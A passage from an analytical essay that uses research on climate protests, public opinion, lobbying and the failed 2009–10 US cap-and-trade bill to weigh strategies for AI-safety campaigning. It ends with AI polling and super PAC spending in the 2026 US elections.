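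The climate studies give some idea of what such a trial might find. Brehm and Gruhl saw the largest increases where concern was low, and most people already tell pollsters that AI worries them. Coverage of AI protests might therefore increase the salience of AI more than concern about it. That would still help campaigners, who most need to reach people who worry about AI but rarely think about it when they vote.

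The radical flank evidence is harder to apply to AI. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for about fifty years when Just Stop Oil blocked traffic, so people had a moderate group to turn to. Few people could name any AI safety group, so Leicht's condition that people can tell moderate groups from confrontational ones would be harder to meet. Extinction Rebellion's protest over AI in November also complicates the comparison, because many people in Britain had already made up their minds about the group for reasons unrelated to AI.

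Even if polls show a clear rise in concern about AI, campaigners will struggle to prove they caused it, because the break-in at Hugging Face and the AI executives' calls for slower development probably each reached more people than any AI protest so far. The executives' warnings resemble the elite cues that moved opinion on climate, but Americans took those cues from politicians in their own party, and executives such as Dario Amodei are not party leaders.

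## Whether public opinion changes climate policy

Campaigners who raise public concern still need governments to act on it. Political scientists have studied whether governments do by comparing the number of new climate and energy policies with measures of public opinion. They usually find a connection, but the number of policies doesn't show whether any of them cut emissions.

### Opinion and the number of new policies

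Schaffer, Oehl and Bernauer (2021), in *Are policymakers responsive to public demand in climate politics?*, measured public opinion from newspapers because polls are hard to compare across countries. They searched two newspapers in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Spain) from 1995 to 2010 and recorded claims that climate policy should be stronger, weaker or unchanged. Their opinion score is the number of claims for more action minus the number for less, divided by all claims. They left out statements by members of the government and comments on policies already adopted, so that a new law couldn't raise the score used to explain it. They measured salience as the share of all articles that covered climate change.

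A shift from evenly balanced claims to entirely favourable ones was associated with about 4.5 more new national policies that year, in a sample where the yearly number ranged from 0 to 16. The link with salience alone was less consistent. The party in power also mattered. A cabinet made up entirely of left-wing parties would adopt an estimated four or so more policies a year than a cabinet with no left-wing parties.

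These results have two weaknesses. First, before the researchers added other factors, their models accounted for about two-thirds or more of the differences between countries but at most 13% of the year-to-year changes within a country. Campaigners hope to cause changes within a country, and the six countries can differ for many reasons besides opinion. Second, the score draws on newspapers, which quote organised groups more readily than ordinary voters. One of the researchers' sample claims comes from the US National Academies of Science, and another from a coalition fighting a wind farm off Cape Cod. Governments may therefore have responded to whoever was winning the argument in the press, and an expert group can win that argument without a mass movement. In the United States, at least, the score did tend to follow the previous year's Gallup polling on the environment.

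*Public opinion and environmental policy output* (Anderson, Böhmelt and Ward, 2017) used the European Union's Eurobarometer polls from 1974 to 2015, which asked how important people thought it was to fight pollution and, in later versions, to protect nature. It compared each year's change in the average answer with the number of renewable-energy policies a country introduced. Its model predicts 0.79 new policies in a year with the sharpest fall in environmental concern and 1.56 in a year with the sharpest rise.

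That is almost double, but few countries see swings that large. A more typical shift, of one standard deviation, is associated with about 0.17 extra policies, so one more policy would correspond to about six such shifts. The researchers also had to assume that people who care about pollution want renewable energy. They call citizen support a "necessary prerequisite" for such policies, but a correlation of this size can't establish that.

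### Does attention matter more than opinion?

Bromley-Trujillo and Poe (2020), in *The importance of salience*, seem to disagree with Schaffer and her colleagues, but much of the disagreement is about terminology. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe found that American states were more likely to adopt climate policies where people saw climate change as a problem and paid more attention to environmental issues. They treat both as kinds of salience, but seeing climate change as a problem is closer to concern, and to what Schaffer and her colleagues count as opinion.

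The remaining difference is smaller than it looks, because the direction of opinion seems to matter more when an issue gets more attention. Schaffer and colleagues matched claims about a particular target, such as buildings or renewable energy, with policies on the same target, and found that favourable claims had a larger effect when coverage of that target was also rising. They found no statistically significant effect of this kind when they combined all climate policies. Favourable claims outnumbered hostile ones in all six countries throughout the period, so extra attention mostly amplified support. Attention to a measure that most people dislike, such as a higher fuel tax, could just as easily defeat it.

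The American study also found that states with a Republican majority in either legislative chamber were less likely to adopt climate policies. Both studies therefore suggest that a campaign may achieve more by affecting who wins the next election than by shifting opinion a little.

### When lobbyists get their way

De Bruycker and Colli (2023), in *Affluence, congruence, and lobbying success in EU climate policy*, asked whether public opinion limits what lobbyists can achieve. They chose six European climate issues on which Eurobarometer had polled the public, and used press coverage and a survey of lobbyists to identify 157 organisations that had tried to influence the outcome. For the 109 with a clear position, they checked what share of Europeans agreed with it and how much the organisation spent on lobbying in a year. Salience, measured by the number of articles about each issue, made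 no significant difference.

According to their model, an organisation had a 34% chance of getting the result it wanted when 40% of the public agreed with it, and an 85% chance when 60% did. Money mattered less. Organisations that spent at least €1 million a year succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 71% for those that spent up to €100,000. Spending also helped only when between 40% and 72% of the public agreed with the organisation. It didn't make up for lower support, and organisations with higher support were likely to succeed without it.

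This is encouraging for campaigners with public support and little money, but the study defined winning generously. If the EU adopted any binding measure on an issue, as it did on five of the six, the researchers counted every organisation that favoured action as a winner. A company that privately got a rule weakened would appear to have lost, and the researchers point out that European businesses more often try to weaken climate rules than to block them. Experts also didn't rate organisations with public support as more influential. Policymakers may have been responding to the public directly, in which case lobbyists who agreed with the public would have counted as winners without influencing the decision.

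### Why majorities don't become law

Voters rank climate below other problems. Nick Mabey, who runs the climate advocacy group E3G, accepts this even though he thinks politicians exaggerate the public backlash. In *Why we need to (keep) talking about climate change*, he writes that voters in Britain and the EU give climate action less priority than they did in 2019–21, when the climate movement was at its height, as the cost of living and immigration have moved up. Climate was still the fifth most important issue for British voters in the 2024 election, but a government can disappoint voters on an issue of that rank and still win.

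Support also falls when people consider the cost. *Public Opinion Foundations of the Clean Energy Transition* (Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley, 2023) reviews experiments in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in which raising the cost of a global climate agreement from 1% to 2% of GDP cut support by 20 percentage points. Other surveys suggest that American households would pay around $80 a year to reduce emissions. That would justify a carbon price of perhaps $2 to $8 a ton, well below a recent estimate that each ton of carbon dioxide does $185 of damage.

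Even so, politicians tend to think the public is less supportive than polls show. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of 101 senior congressional aides about five issues, including limits on carbon pollution. The aides misjudged opinion in their districts and states on all five, often by assuming that constituents were more conservative than they were. Those with more contact with businesses and conservative groups made larger errors. In an experiment, aides were more likely to treat a letter as representative of their constituents if it came from a business than from ordinary constituents. Fewer than one in ten of the aides invited took part, though those who did resembled congressional aides in general on most characteristics.

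The pattern recurs elsewhere:

| Who guessed | What they guessed | How far off they were |
|---|---|---|
| 100 British MPs, 2024–25 | Support for four climate policies | 7 to 16 points too low |
| The same MPs | Opposition to home insulation grants or loans | 18%, against 6% in a poll |
| The same MPs | Opposition to taxing products by environmental damage | 38%, against 20% in a poll |
| 1,599 German politicians or their offices, 2024 | Share of people willing to give 1% of their income | 29 or 56 points too low, depending on the survey |
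| 191 delegates to a UN environment meeting | Public support for climate action | 37%, against 69% in earlier research |

The British figures on support come from evidence that the Cambridge researcher Tanase gave to Parliament in April 2025. The figures on opposition come from Therapy Toronto's *Politicians vastly overestimate public opposition to climate policies, study finds*. The German figures come from *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, by Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues, and the UN figures from the Environmental Change Institute's *policymakers underestimate public support climate action*.

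These errors may affect what politicians do. Tanase found that MPs who thought a policy had little public support were less willing to speak up for it, even after she accounted for their own views of it. In the published study, this held for the product tax but not for insulation, which is less controversial. Showing half the MPs real poll results barely improved their guesses about other policies, so sending a legislator a poll may not be enough. A letter from a voter might do more, as PauseAI hopes, but the American experiment suggests that a legislator's staff may give it less weight than a letter from a company.

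### Are the politicians wrong?

How far people underestimate the share of Germans who would give up 1% of their income depends on which survey is right. Sevincer and colleagues compared the same guesses with two surveys meant to represent the German population. The guesses were 29 points too low by one survey and 56 points too low by the other, so the surveys must differ by about 27 points. Saying yes in a survey also doesn't commit anyone to paying.

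A politician who misreads the polls could therefore still be right about how people will vote in the next election. Gazmararian and colleagues mention that voters in Washington state rejected a carbon price in a referendum, and that a fuel tax helped set off France's "yellow vest" protests. Politicians may be guessing how people will feel after opponents have spent months describing a policy's costs.

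Two findings count against that excuse. Tanase's MPs overestimated how far support falls when people learn what a policy costs, although cautious politicians claim to understand this. In Pennsylvania, residents preferred large solar projects to natural gas projects by seven percentage points, but local officials misjudged that preference, according to Corporate Knights' *Politicians think climate policies are much less popular than they actually are*. If residents were simply saying yes to whatever a pollster described, they would have supported gas as much as solar.

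Gazmararian and colleagues argue that public opinion works mainly by limiting the influence of interest groups. The strength of that limit depends on how visible an issue is, how much people care about it compared with other issues, and how well they understand how a policy's costs and benefits would affect them. When few people are paying attention, lobbies can deal with legislators under little public pressure, much as Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts. When people are paying attention but are unsure about the costs, lobbies can tell them what to fear. Lobbies have the least influence when voters care about an issue and already know what they would gain.

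On this view, public opinion can rule out some laws without determining which of the others pass. This fits De Bruycker and Colli's finding that money matters only when public support is in the middle range. The view also suggests that campaigners should pay attention to how a law distributes its costs, because a badly designed law gives opponents an easy argument.

### The Big Ask and Britain's Climate Change Act

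Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 shows that a campaign can turn broad support into law. The Act required an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. It made governments set a limit on emissions for each five-year period and created an independent committee to advise on the limits and report on progress.

Friends of the Earth had started campaigning for such a law in 2005. Its campaign, the Big Ask, had the singer Thom Yorke as its public face, but it relied mostly on supporters writing to or visiting their MPs to ask them to sign a parliamentary motion for a climate bill that would cut emissions every year. The motion had no legal force, but 412 of the 646 MPs eventually signed it. Hearing directly from constituents could show MPs that they were underestimating public support, the problem that Tanase later measured.

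The Labour government didn't promise a climate bill until competition from other parties gave it a stronger reason to. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005 and used the environment to show that his party had changed. He visited a melting glacier in the Arctic, fought the 2006 local elections with the slogan "Vote Blue, Go Green", and joined Friends of the Earth that September in calling for a climate bill. The Liberal Democrats already supported one, so Labour risked looking like the least green of the three main parties. It announced a bill in November, about two weeks after the economist Nicholas Stern told the Treasury that ignoring climate change would cost more than tackling it.

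Party competition therefore explains the timing better than the campaign does, but the campaign probably had more influence on the content. Cameron would have wanted a green image anyway, but without the Big Ask he could have settled for a gesture such as planting trees. Because Friends of the Earth had a specific bill ready, he could endorse it in a day, and Labour then had to match a legal commitment instead of a slogan. Campaigners didn't get everything they wanted. The government chose five-year limits over annual ones, and raised its target from 60% to 80% only after the new committee recommended it.

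The House of Commons passed the UK's Climate Change Bill by 463 votes to 3 in October 2008, during the financial crisis. The bill was easy to support partly because it set targets without immediately raising heating bills, and left later governments to decide who would pay.

This account relies on the order of events, so it can't establish how much the campaign mattered. It suggests that a campaign can achieve the most when rival parties are competing for the same voters. That competition is harder to create when one party has already decided that those voters will support the other.

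The Act then survived several changes of government, and Parliament strengthened its target to net zero in 2019. In earlier research by the environmental think tank Green Alliance, though, MPs described climate as an "outsider" issue and felt little pressure from voters to lead on it. In Green Alliance's *Sustaining the political mandate for climate action* (2023), nearly all the MPs interviewed supported the Act and said they had a stronger mandate from constituents than before.

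Agreement between the parties ended soon afterwards. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election, and Reform UK also campaigns against net zero. Mabey argues that party strategy explains the split better than public opinion does. He points out that 62% of people who voted Reform in 2024 said it was important for the government to care about climate action. He has an interest in making this argument, but if he is right, the competition between parties that can create a popular law can also threaten it.

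### The Inflation Reduction Act and its partial repeal

Supporters of the US Inflation Reduction Act tried to design a law that would last. After a 2009–10 climate bill to put a price on carbon failed, they avoided charging people for pollution. The 2022 law offered tax credits for clean power, electric cars and home improvements, paid for partly by closing tax loopholes. It also rewarded companies for manufacturing in the United States, and many of the new jobs went to Republican states. Gazmararian and colleagues think this focus on visible benefits probably helped the law pass.

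The Inflation Reduction Act passed without a single Republican vote, and there were already reasons to doubt its future. Many people didn't know about its benefits or didn't believe in them. In December 2022, only 34% of Americans thought the law would reduce global warming or the cost of electricity. In another survey, 71% were uncertain whether the government would keep its promises to invest in their communities. A month after the law passed, about half the public thought Republicans were likely to try to reverse it, though Republican voters were less likely to expect this.

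In July 2025, President Trump signed a tax and spending law that reversed much of it. Credits for buying electric cars ended that September, and credits for home solar panels and insulation ended in December. Wind and solar farms qualified for credits only if developers started building by 4 July 2026 or finished by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries survived into the 2030s.

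The repeal followed a change in who held power, not a collapse in public concern. Concern was close to Gallup's record in the spring of 2026, less than a year after the repeal. The new majority wanted money for tax cuts, and a law that spends public money to avoid imposing visible costs is an obvious place to find it.

Local benefits also protected the law less than its supporters had hoped. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans warned their leaders against full repeal because companies were already investing in their districts. Almost all of those still in the House a year later voted for the 2025 law. Perhaps they won the longer deadlines and the surviving credits in return, which would fit Eric Biber's view that the repeal would have been harsher without a clean-energy industry to resist it.

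The American law brought bigger immediate benefits than Britain's Act but had far less cross-party support, and it lost many of its main provisions within three years. Comparing two laws in different political systems can't establish that cross-party support caused the different outcomes. Britain's Act also cost the treasury little by itself, so repealing it would have saved little money.

The American law has weakened further since the repeal. In August 2025 the Treasury made it harder for large wind and solar projects to show that they had started construction, and the deadline for starting has now passed. Congress would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to restore the credits while he is president.

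## Lobbying and the failure of the US climate bill of 2009–10

The American Clean Energy and Security Act, better known as the Waxman–Markey bill after its Democratic sponsors, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, would have put a price on carbon. Its failure shaped the Inflation Reduction Act. People on every side of the argument about public pressure cite that failure, variously blaming industry lobbying, environmental groups that made deals with business and neglected the public, the recession, President Obama, or the Senate's rules.

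### From the House to the Senate

Under *cap and trade*, a government limits total emissions by issuing a fixed number of permits to pollute, and it issues fewer each year. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to companies that can't, so most cuts happen where they cost least.

Congress had used a similar system since 1990 to reduce the power-station pollution that causes acid rain, and it had worked better and cost less than expected. Waxman–Markey would have extended the idea to most of the economy. Its targets were to cut the emissions it covered by 17% from their 2005 level by 2020 and by 83% by 2050. To win over industry, its sponsors planned to give away about 60% of the permits over the life of the policy.

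The House of Representatives passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats against. That August, activists from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted Democratic members of Congress at public meetings in their districts.

A Senate minority could block the bill unless 60 of the 100 senators voted to end debate. Some Democrats from coal and oil states were certain to vote no, so supporters needed Republicans. Meng (2014), in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, traces how the bill's prospects changed. The Republican senator Lindsey Graham joined the negotiations in November 2009. In December, UN talks in Copenhagen ended without a new binding agreement. In January 2010, the Republican Scott Brown won the Massachusetts seat that Edward Kennedy had held until his death, so the Democrats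 no longer had 60 votes. Graham pulled out on 23 April, and on 22 July the Democratic leaders gave up on the bill without holding a vote.

### How two economists measured the effect of lobbying

Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all US lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010, according to Kyle Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*. But US lobbying records don't show whether a company supported or opposed a bill, and its public statements may not be reliable. In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), Meng and Ashwin Rode used financial markets to work out which companies stood to gain.

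They started with the betting website Intrade, where people could trade a contract that paid out only if cap and trade became law by the end of 2010. If such a contract pays $1, a price of 40 cents suggests that traders put the chance of passage at about 40%. The price rose and fell with the political news, so it gave the economists a running estimate of the bill's chances.

They then compared those changes with share prices. If a company's shares tended to fall when the bill's chances rose, investors presumably expected the bill to hurt the company, and the size of the fall suggests how much. For example, if a company's shares drop by half a percent when the chance of passage rises by ten percentage points, a rise from no chance to certain passage would lower the company's value by about 5%.

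The next step was to match these expected gains and losses with lobbying reports, which list the bills each company tried to influence. Companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying. The expected winners included General Electric and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, while the expected losers included Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford, according to Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*.

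Lobbying by companies expected to lose from the bill was more effective than lobbying by those expected to gain. Meng and Rode estimated the effect on the bill's chances using a game-theoretic model in which each company lobbies for its own benefit, given that others do the same. They calculated that the bill would have had a 55% chance of passing without any lobbying, and that lobbying by both sides lowered this to 42%.

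Meng and Rode put the expected social cost of that 13-point fall at $60 billion. That is about 13% of $467 billion, the figure Gabbatiss says they used for the worldwide climate damage that the bill's emissions cuts would have prevented. The $60 billion is an average over two possible outcomes, since the world would avoid all of that damage if the bill passed and none of it if the bill failed. It also leaves out the bill's cost to companies. Meng had earlier estimated that the bill would reduce the value of listed American firms by about $150 billion, or 1%.

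### How far to trust the estimate

Only 143 people traded the contract on the betting market, for a total of about $190,000, and two of them did much of the trading. In the 2014 paper, Meng found similar results after leaving out the days when either of those two traded. Investors also seemed to understand the bill in some detail. The bill would have given free permits to many manufacturers in industries that spent more than 5% of the value of their output on energy. Its estimated effect on company value was about six percentage points more favorable for companies just above that threshold than for those just below it.

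These checks make it more credible that share prices showed who would gain and lose from the bill. They can't confirm the estimated effect of lobbying on the bill's chance of passing, because nobody can observe what would have happened without lobbying. The difference between winners and losers is also less certain than the headlines suggested. In 2014, Meng studied the same bill with an earlier version of the method and found no statistically significant difference in how effective the two groups' lobbying spending was. He and Rode later found a difference, and the 13-point estimate depends on it.

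Other research suggests that lobbying usually has much less influence on whether a proposal becomes law. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) examined 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008. It tracked individual policies rather than whole bills because Congress often drops a proposal from one bill and passes it in another. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. A group that lobbied alone would have to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 points.

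That can still be a good investment. The average policy was worth over $500 million to an interest group, so a 1.2-point change was worth about $6 million, twice what it cost. Companies may therefore spend heavily on lobbying even when it rarely decides the result.

Kang's average doesn't refute the estimate for Waxman–Markey, because more than 70% of the policies she studied never reached the floor of either house, and most attracted far less attention than an economy-wide carbon price. But her result is a good reason not to assume that industry lobbying lowers the chances of every bill it opposes by 13 percentage points.

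### Why the winners got less for their money

The expected winners spent more on lobbying than the expected losers, according to EPIC, the University of Chicago energy institute where Rode worked, but Gabbatiss says the two groups spent comparable sums. On either account, the opponents' success didn't come from a bigger lobbying budget.

Meng and Rode told Gabbatiss that those who stood to lose from the bill may have been better at organising, at working out how it would affect them, or at lobbying on related issues. They didn't have the data to tell which explanation was right.

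The Senate's rules are another possible explanation. Supporters needed the votes of 60 senators who wanted different things, while opponents needed only 41 to block the bill. What the winners lobbied for may also matter. A utility that expected to profit from free permits could lobby for a larger share of them without caring much whether the bill passed, and its spending would still count as lobbying by a winner.

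For both groups, each additional dollar also had less effect the more they had already spent, according to emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

Over a longer period, opponents of climate policy appear to have spent more than supporters. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu 2024, updated 2026) examines federal lobbying by listed American companies from 2001 to 2025. Companies that lobbied against climate policy spent an average of $267,000 a year doing so, and those that lobbied for it spent $195,000. Oil and gas companies and utilities spent the most on opposition. Utilities also spent the most on support, because those that rely on nuclear power stand to gain from rules that hurt those that burn coal and gas.

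Leippold and colleagues inferred each company's position mainly from whether its executives gave money to Republicans or Democrats. This method could misclassify a company whose Republican managers wanted a climate bill, but its results broadly agreed with independent ratings of companies' climate positions. Share prices also support the method. When Graham abandoned the Senate negotiations, companies that had lobbied harder against the bill gained value relative to others in their industries, evidently because investors thought the bill would have cost those companies money.

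### Skocpol's case against the insiders

In *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) attributes the bill's failure less to corporate lobbying than to how its supporters organised. In 2007 several large environmental groups and more than two dozen companies launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). Its members spent two years negotiating a detailed cap-and-trade plan, which they published days before Obama took office. They assumed that corporate support would bring Republican votes.

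Skocpol thinks joining companies in USCAP put the environmental groups in a weak position. A company could negotiate the best possible terms inside USCAP while belonging to a trade association that fought the bill. The environmental groups had no similar option, because campaigning for a stronger bill would break the agreement with their partners. So they kept conceding free permits and other exceptions, and when corporate support failed to win over enough senators, they had no other strategy.

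The campaign's supporters also spent heavily to win over the public, mostly on advertising. Besides Gore's "We" campaign, Clean Energy Works spent about $50 million on mass advertising and reportedly sent about 200 organisers to 28 states. The advertisements promised "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security" without explaining what the bill would do for anyone in particular. In a May 2009 Rasmussen poll, only 24% of Americans said they understood what cap and trade meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and told families it would raise their energy bills by up to $3,100 a year.

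Skocpol's third cause is the change in the Republican Party. The parties in Congress had been moving apart on the environment since about 1990, and by 2009 Republicans who compromised could expect a challenge from the right. She points to John McCain, who had sponsored two earlier cap-and-trade bills but faced a radio host backed by Tea Party supporters in his 2010 primary. The challenger was already campaigning while the Senate negotiated. She also mentions Mike Castle, a Republican congressman who had supported cap and trade and lost a Senate primary in September 2010. That was two months after the Senate gave up on the bill, so his defeat can explain only what Republicans did afterwards.

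### The comparison with health reform

In March 2010, while the climate bill was failing, Congress passed Obama's health insurance law. Skocpol compares the two campaigns because they faced the same president, Congress and recession. Supporters of both also made deals with business. She thinks much of the difference came from a coalition, Health Care for America Now (HCAN), which had no counterpart in the climate campaign.

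HCAN brought together trade unions, consumer groups and community organisations. It began organising in 2008, before Obama's election. It eventually raised $47 million, less than Clean Energy Works alone reportedly spent on advertising. Its members agreed on detailed demands, the most important of which was a public insurance plan to compete with private insurers. Local groups pressed these demands on nearly every Democrat in Congress, including those who already claimed to support reform.

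After Brown's victory threatened the health law, HCAN dropped that demand but kept pressing Democrats to pass what remained. Climate groups did not unite around a weaker bill in the same way. Some on the left, such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, had always disliked the bargain with business, and they objected when Senate negotiators offered to weaken the government's existing powers over greenhouse gases. When an oil rig operated by BP exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, no national network was ready to turn public anger into pressure on senators.

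The comparison is useful, but health reform had other advantages. Democrats had wanted it for decades, and the Senate passed its version on Christmas Eve 2009 without a Republican vote, while the party still had 60 seats. After Brown won and Democrats lost the 60th seat, they could make the final changes to health reform through a budget procedure that needed only a simple majority. The climate bill had not yet passed the Senate. Health reform also promised people benefits they could easily picture, such as insurance after losing a job.

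Skocpol's own interviews contain some contrary evidence. People who worked on the health law in Washington, especially in the Senate, told her and a colleague that HCAN had made little difference. They may have been right, or they may have underestimated pressure that members of Congress felt mainly in their districts. Nobody has estimated HCAN's effect the way Meng and Rode estimated the effect of corporate lobbying.

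### The recession, the president and the Senate

Many environmentalists told Skocpol that the financial crisis of 2008 had made a climate bill impossible. She replies that the House passed the bill in the middle of the recession, and that Congress passed the even more complicated health law before the economy had recovered. Public concern about the climate had also started to fall in 2007, before the recession began. These are good reasons to doubt that the recession made failure certain, but it could still have made voters more afraid of higher energy prices. Because the bill was only a few votes short, a little extra opposition could have been enough to defeat it.

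Others blame Obama for weak leadership and for putting health reform first. Skocpol heard the same complaint about his leadership from people who had worked on health reform, which passed. Obama and his staff helped find the last votes for the climate bill in the House, and an aide to Markey said it would have failed without their help. In the Senate, Obama's chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told climate campaigners to "get me some Republicans". Skocpol doubts Obama could have persuaded Republicans who had already turned down environmentalists they had worked with for years.

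The 60-vote rule is harder to dismiss, and Skocpol accepts that it made failure unsurprising. Earlier cap-and-trade proposals had won 43 votes in 2003, 38 in 2005 and 48 in 2008. Supporters said at least six absent senators would also have backed the last one, which suggests a Senate run by simple majority might have passed a climate bill. But senators can support a bill more freely when they know it will fail, so those votes may overstate support.

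How likely the bill was to pass also affects how much blame lobbyists deserve. Skocpol calls USCAP's strategy "virtually impossible to pull off" in the politics of the time. If so, the bill never had a 55% chance of passing, and lobbying couldn't have lowered its chances by 13 points. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if industry helped create the political conditions Skocpol describes. Meng and Rode counted only the spending that companies reported as lobbying, which leaves out advertisements, think tanks and money for conservative activists.

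### How much the environmental side spent

Matthew Nisbet argued in *Climate Shift* that environmental groups had raised enough money to compete with their opponents, so a lack of money couldn't explain their defeat. Skocpol thinks he considerably overstated their resources, but agrees that the campaign for cap and trade was probably better funded than any earlier campaign for an environmental law. A handful of foundations had committed more than $1.1 billion over five years to a new organisation, ClimateWorks, although that money was for climate work worldwide, not only for an American bill.

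Robert Brulle, who disputed Nisbet's comparison, found that climate change accounted for about 4% of US lobbying spending between 2000 and 2016, or more than $2 billion (Gabbatiss gives the amount in pounds, apparently by mistake). He found that fossil-fuel, transport and utility companies did most of this lobbying, and that their spending "dwarfed" that of environmental groups and renewable energy companies. But companies in those industries were not all on the same side (utilities, for example, were divided), so the total overstates what opponents spent.

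Brulle also estimates that the people who cast doubt on climate change spent considerably less overall than the environmental movement. He told Skocpol's readers that he thinks they got more for their money because they spent it on influencing politics and culture, while environmental groups spent most of theirs on developing solutions. Nisbet and Brulle can both be partly right, since a movement may have the larger total budget and still lose the contest over lobbying.

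### The longer campaign of doubt

Opponents had been organizing against limits on emissions for two decades before the Senate took up the bill. In 1989 oil, coal, car and manufacturing interests formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against binding emissions cuts and questioned whether humans were warming the planet. Its own technical advisers wrote in 1995 that the basic science of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied". Several large members, including BP and Ford, had left by 2000, and the coalition closed in 2002.

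Exxon scientist James Black warned the company's executives in 1977 that burning fossil fuels was probably changing the climate. Geoffrey Supran and two colleagues later compared forecasts by the company's scientists between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed, and judged 63% to 83% of them accurate. In public, the company stressed how uncertain the science was. In a 2021 recording that Leippold and colleagues cite, an ExxonMobil lobbyist said the company had fought climate science through "shadow groups".

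Companies could distance themselves from such claims by letting others make them. Skocpol describes research by Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman, who found 141 English-language books published between 1972 and 2005 that disputed environmental problems. Conservative think tanks had published 130 of them or had ties to their authors. The number of such books grew quickly in the 1990s, after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio made climate change a subject for treaties. Brulle thinks ideological donors may have contributed even more than companies did, but this is hard to know because many gave anonymously.

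Television carried these arguments to a much larger audience. The political scientist Frederick Mayer found that Fox News, the network most popular with conservatives, ran 39 climate stories in 2006 and 190 in 2007. In February 2007, when a major UN report on climate science appeared and Gore's film won its Academy Award, Fox presenters and guests began to describe global warming as a hoax or a left-wing religion. Polls showed doubt rising after 2006, particularly among Republicans.

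It is unclear how much of that rise Fox caused. Viewers who already distrusted Gore may have chosen a network that agreed with them, and Republican politicians were attacking climate policy at the same time. Skocpol also concedes that the increase in sceptical books doesn't prove the books changed how Republicans voted in Congress. But the campaign only needed to convince the minority of Americans who decide Republican primaries, since a handful of Republican senators could have saved the bill.

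### What the two camps can take from it

People who want mass pressure on AI policy can fairly cite the bill's failure as evidence against relying on insiders alone. USCAP had expert plans, corporate partners, generous funding and a sympathetic president, but few voters who would punish a senator for abandoning the bill. HCAN is an awkward model for PauseAI, though, because it was a coalition of existing organisations with paid staff, worked alongside the insiders, and gave up its main demand to save a compromise. PauseAI, with its single demand, would have to decide whether to help pass a weaker law.

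Supporters of expert advocacy can reply that bargaining did get the bill through the House, and that better bargaining might have done more. Meng and Rode tested other designs in their model and found that giving more free permits to companies that opposed the bill could have improved its chances. A government might similarly offer AI companies a single federal standard in place of differing state laws, though many safety advocates would consider that too large a concession. Skocpol's account of USCAP also gives advocates reason to be wary of corporate partners. An AI company can endorse a bill in public while its trade association works to weaken it, so advocates would need to watch a partner's lobbying as well as its public statements.

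Those who think climate is a poor guide to AI can point to the $3,100 figure in the "cap and tax" campaign, because opponents of a law on AI testing could not warn about higher household energy bills.

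## AI, voters and industry money in the 2026 US elections

The 2026 elections were the first large test of whether Americans who worry about AI vote on the issue. Super PACs spent more than $70 million to elect candidates who shared their views on AI. Household energy bills also became an issue in AI politics, and they hurt the industry rather than its critics. Many voters blamed rising electricity prices on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and candidates from South Carolina to Texas campaigned against the centres.

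### What Americans think about AI

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September survey of 2,140 US adults by the polling centre AP-NORC. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including more than half of Republicans, and only 8% said too slowly. Another question found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, far more than preferred either one.

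In the same survey, about eight in ten respondents thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, which President Trump cites as a reason not to slow down.

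Data centres are even less popular. In May 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their community, as Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports. In an October CNBC poll, 63% of respondents opposed a nearby data centre and 13% supported one. The share of Americans who were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year, according to *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026).

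The answer about human control may be weaker support for safety advocates' cause than it seems, because surveys that rank people's fears usually place job loss near the top and loss of control near the bottom. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer. Anthropic's survey produced a similar order.

Both results can be right. AP-NORC's respondents could call every goal important because they didn't have to choose among them. "Human control" is also a broad phrase. A truck driver might take it to mean a person behind the wheel, and a job applicant might take it to mean a person reading her application, without either having thought about a model that escapes its developer's control.

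AI was also gaining importance from a low starting point. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. In June, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that AI had risen more than any other issue but still ranked 29th.

### Where the money came from

Leading the Future wants light regulation and *preemption*, a federal rule that overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to Gage, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

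Public First started a few months later to oppose it, and also has an arm for each party. It wants binding rules for frontier developers and hopes to win both parties' support for them. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and some Anthropic researchers also donated. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave far more to the network's nonprofit arm, on condition that the money not go towards elections. The condition keeps Anthropic's gift out of campaign advertisements, but the gift may free other donors' money to pay for them.

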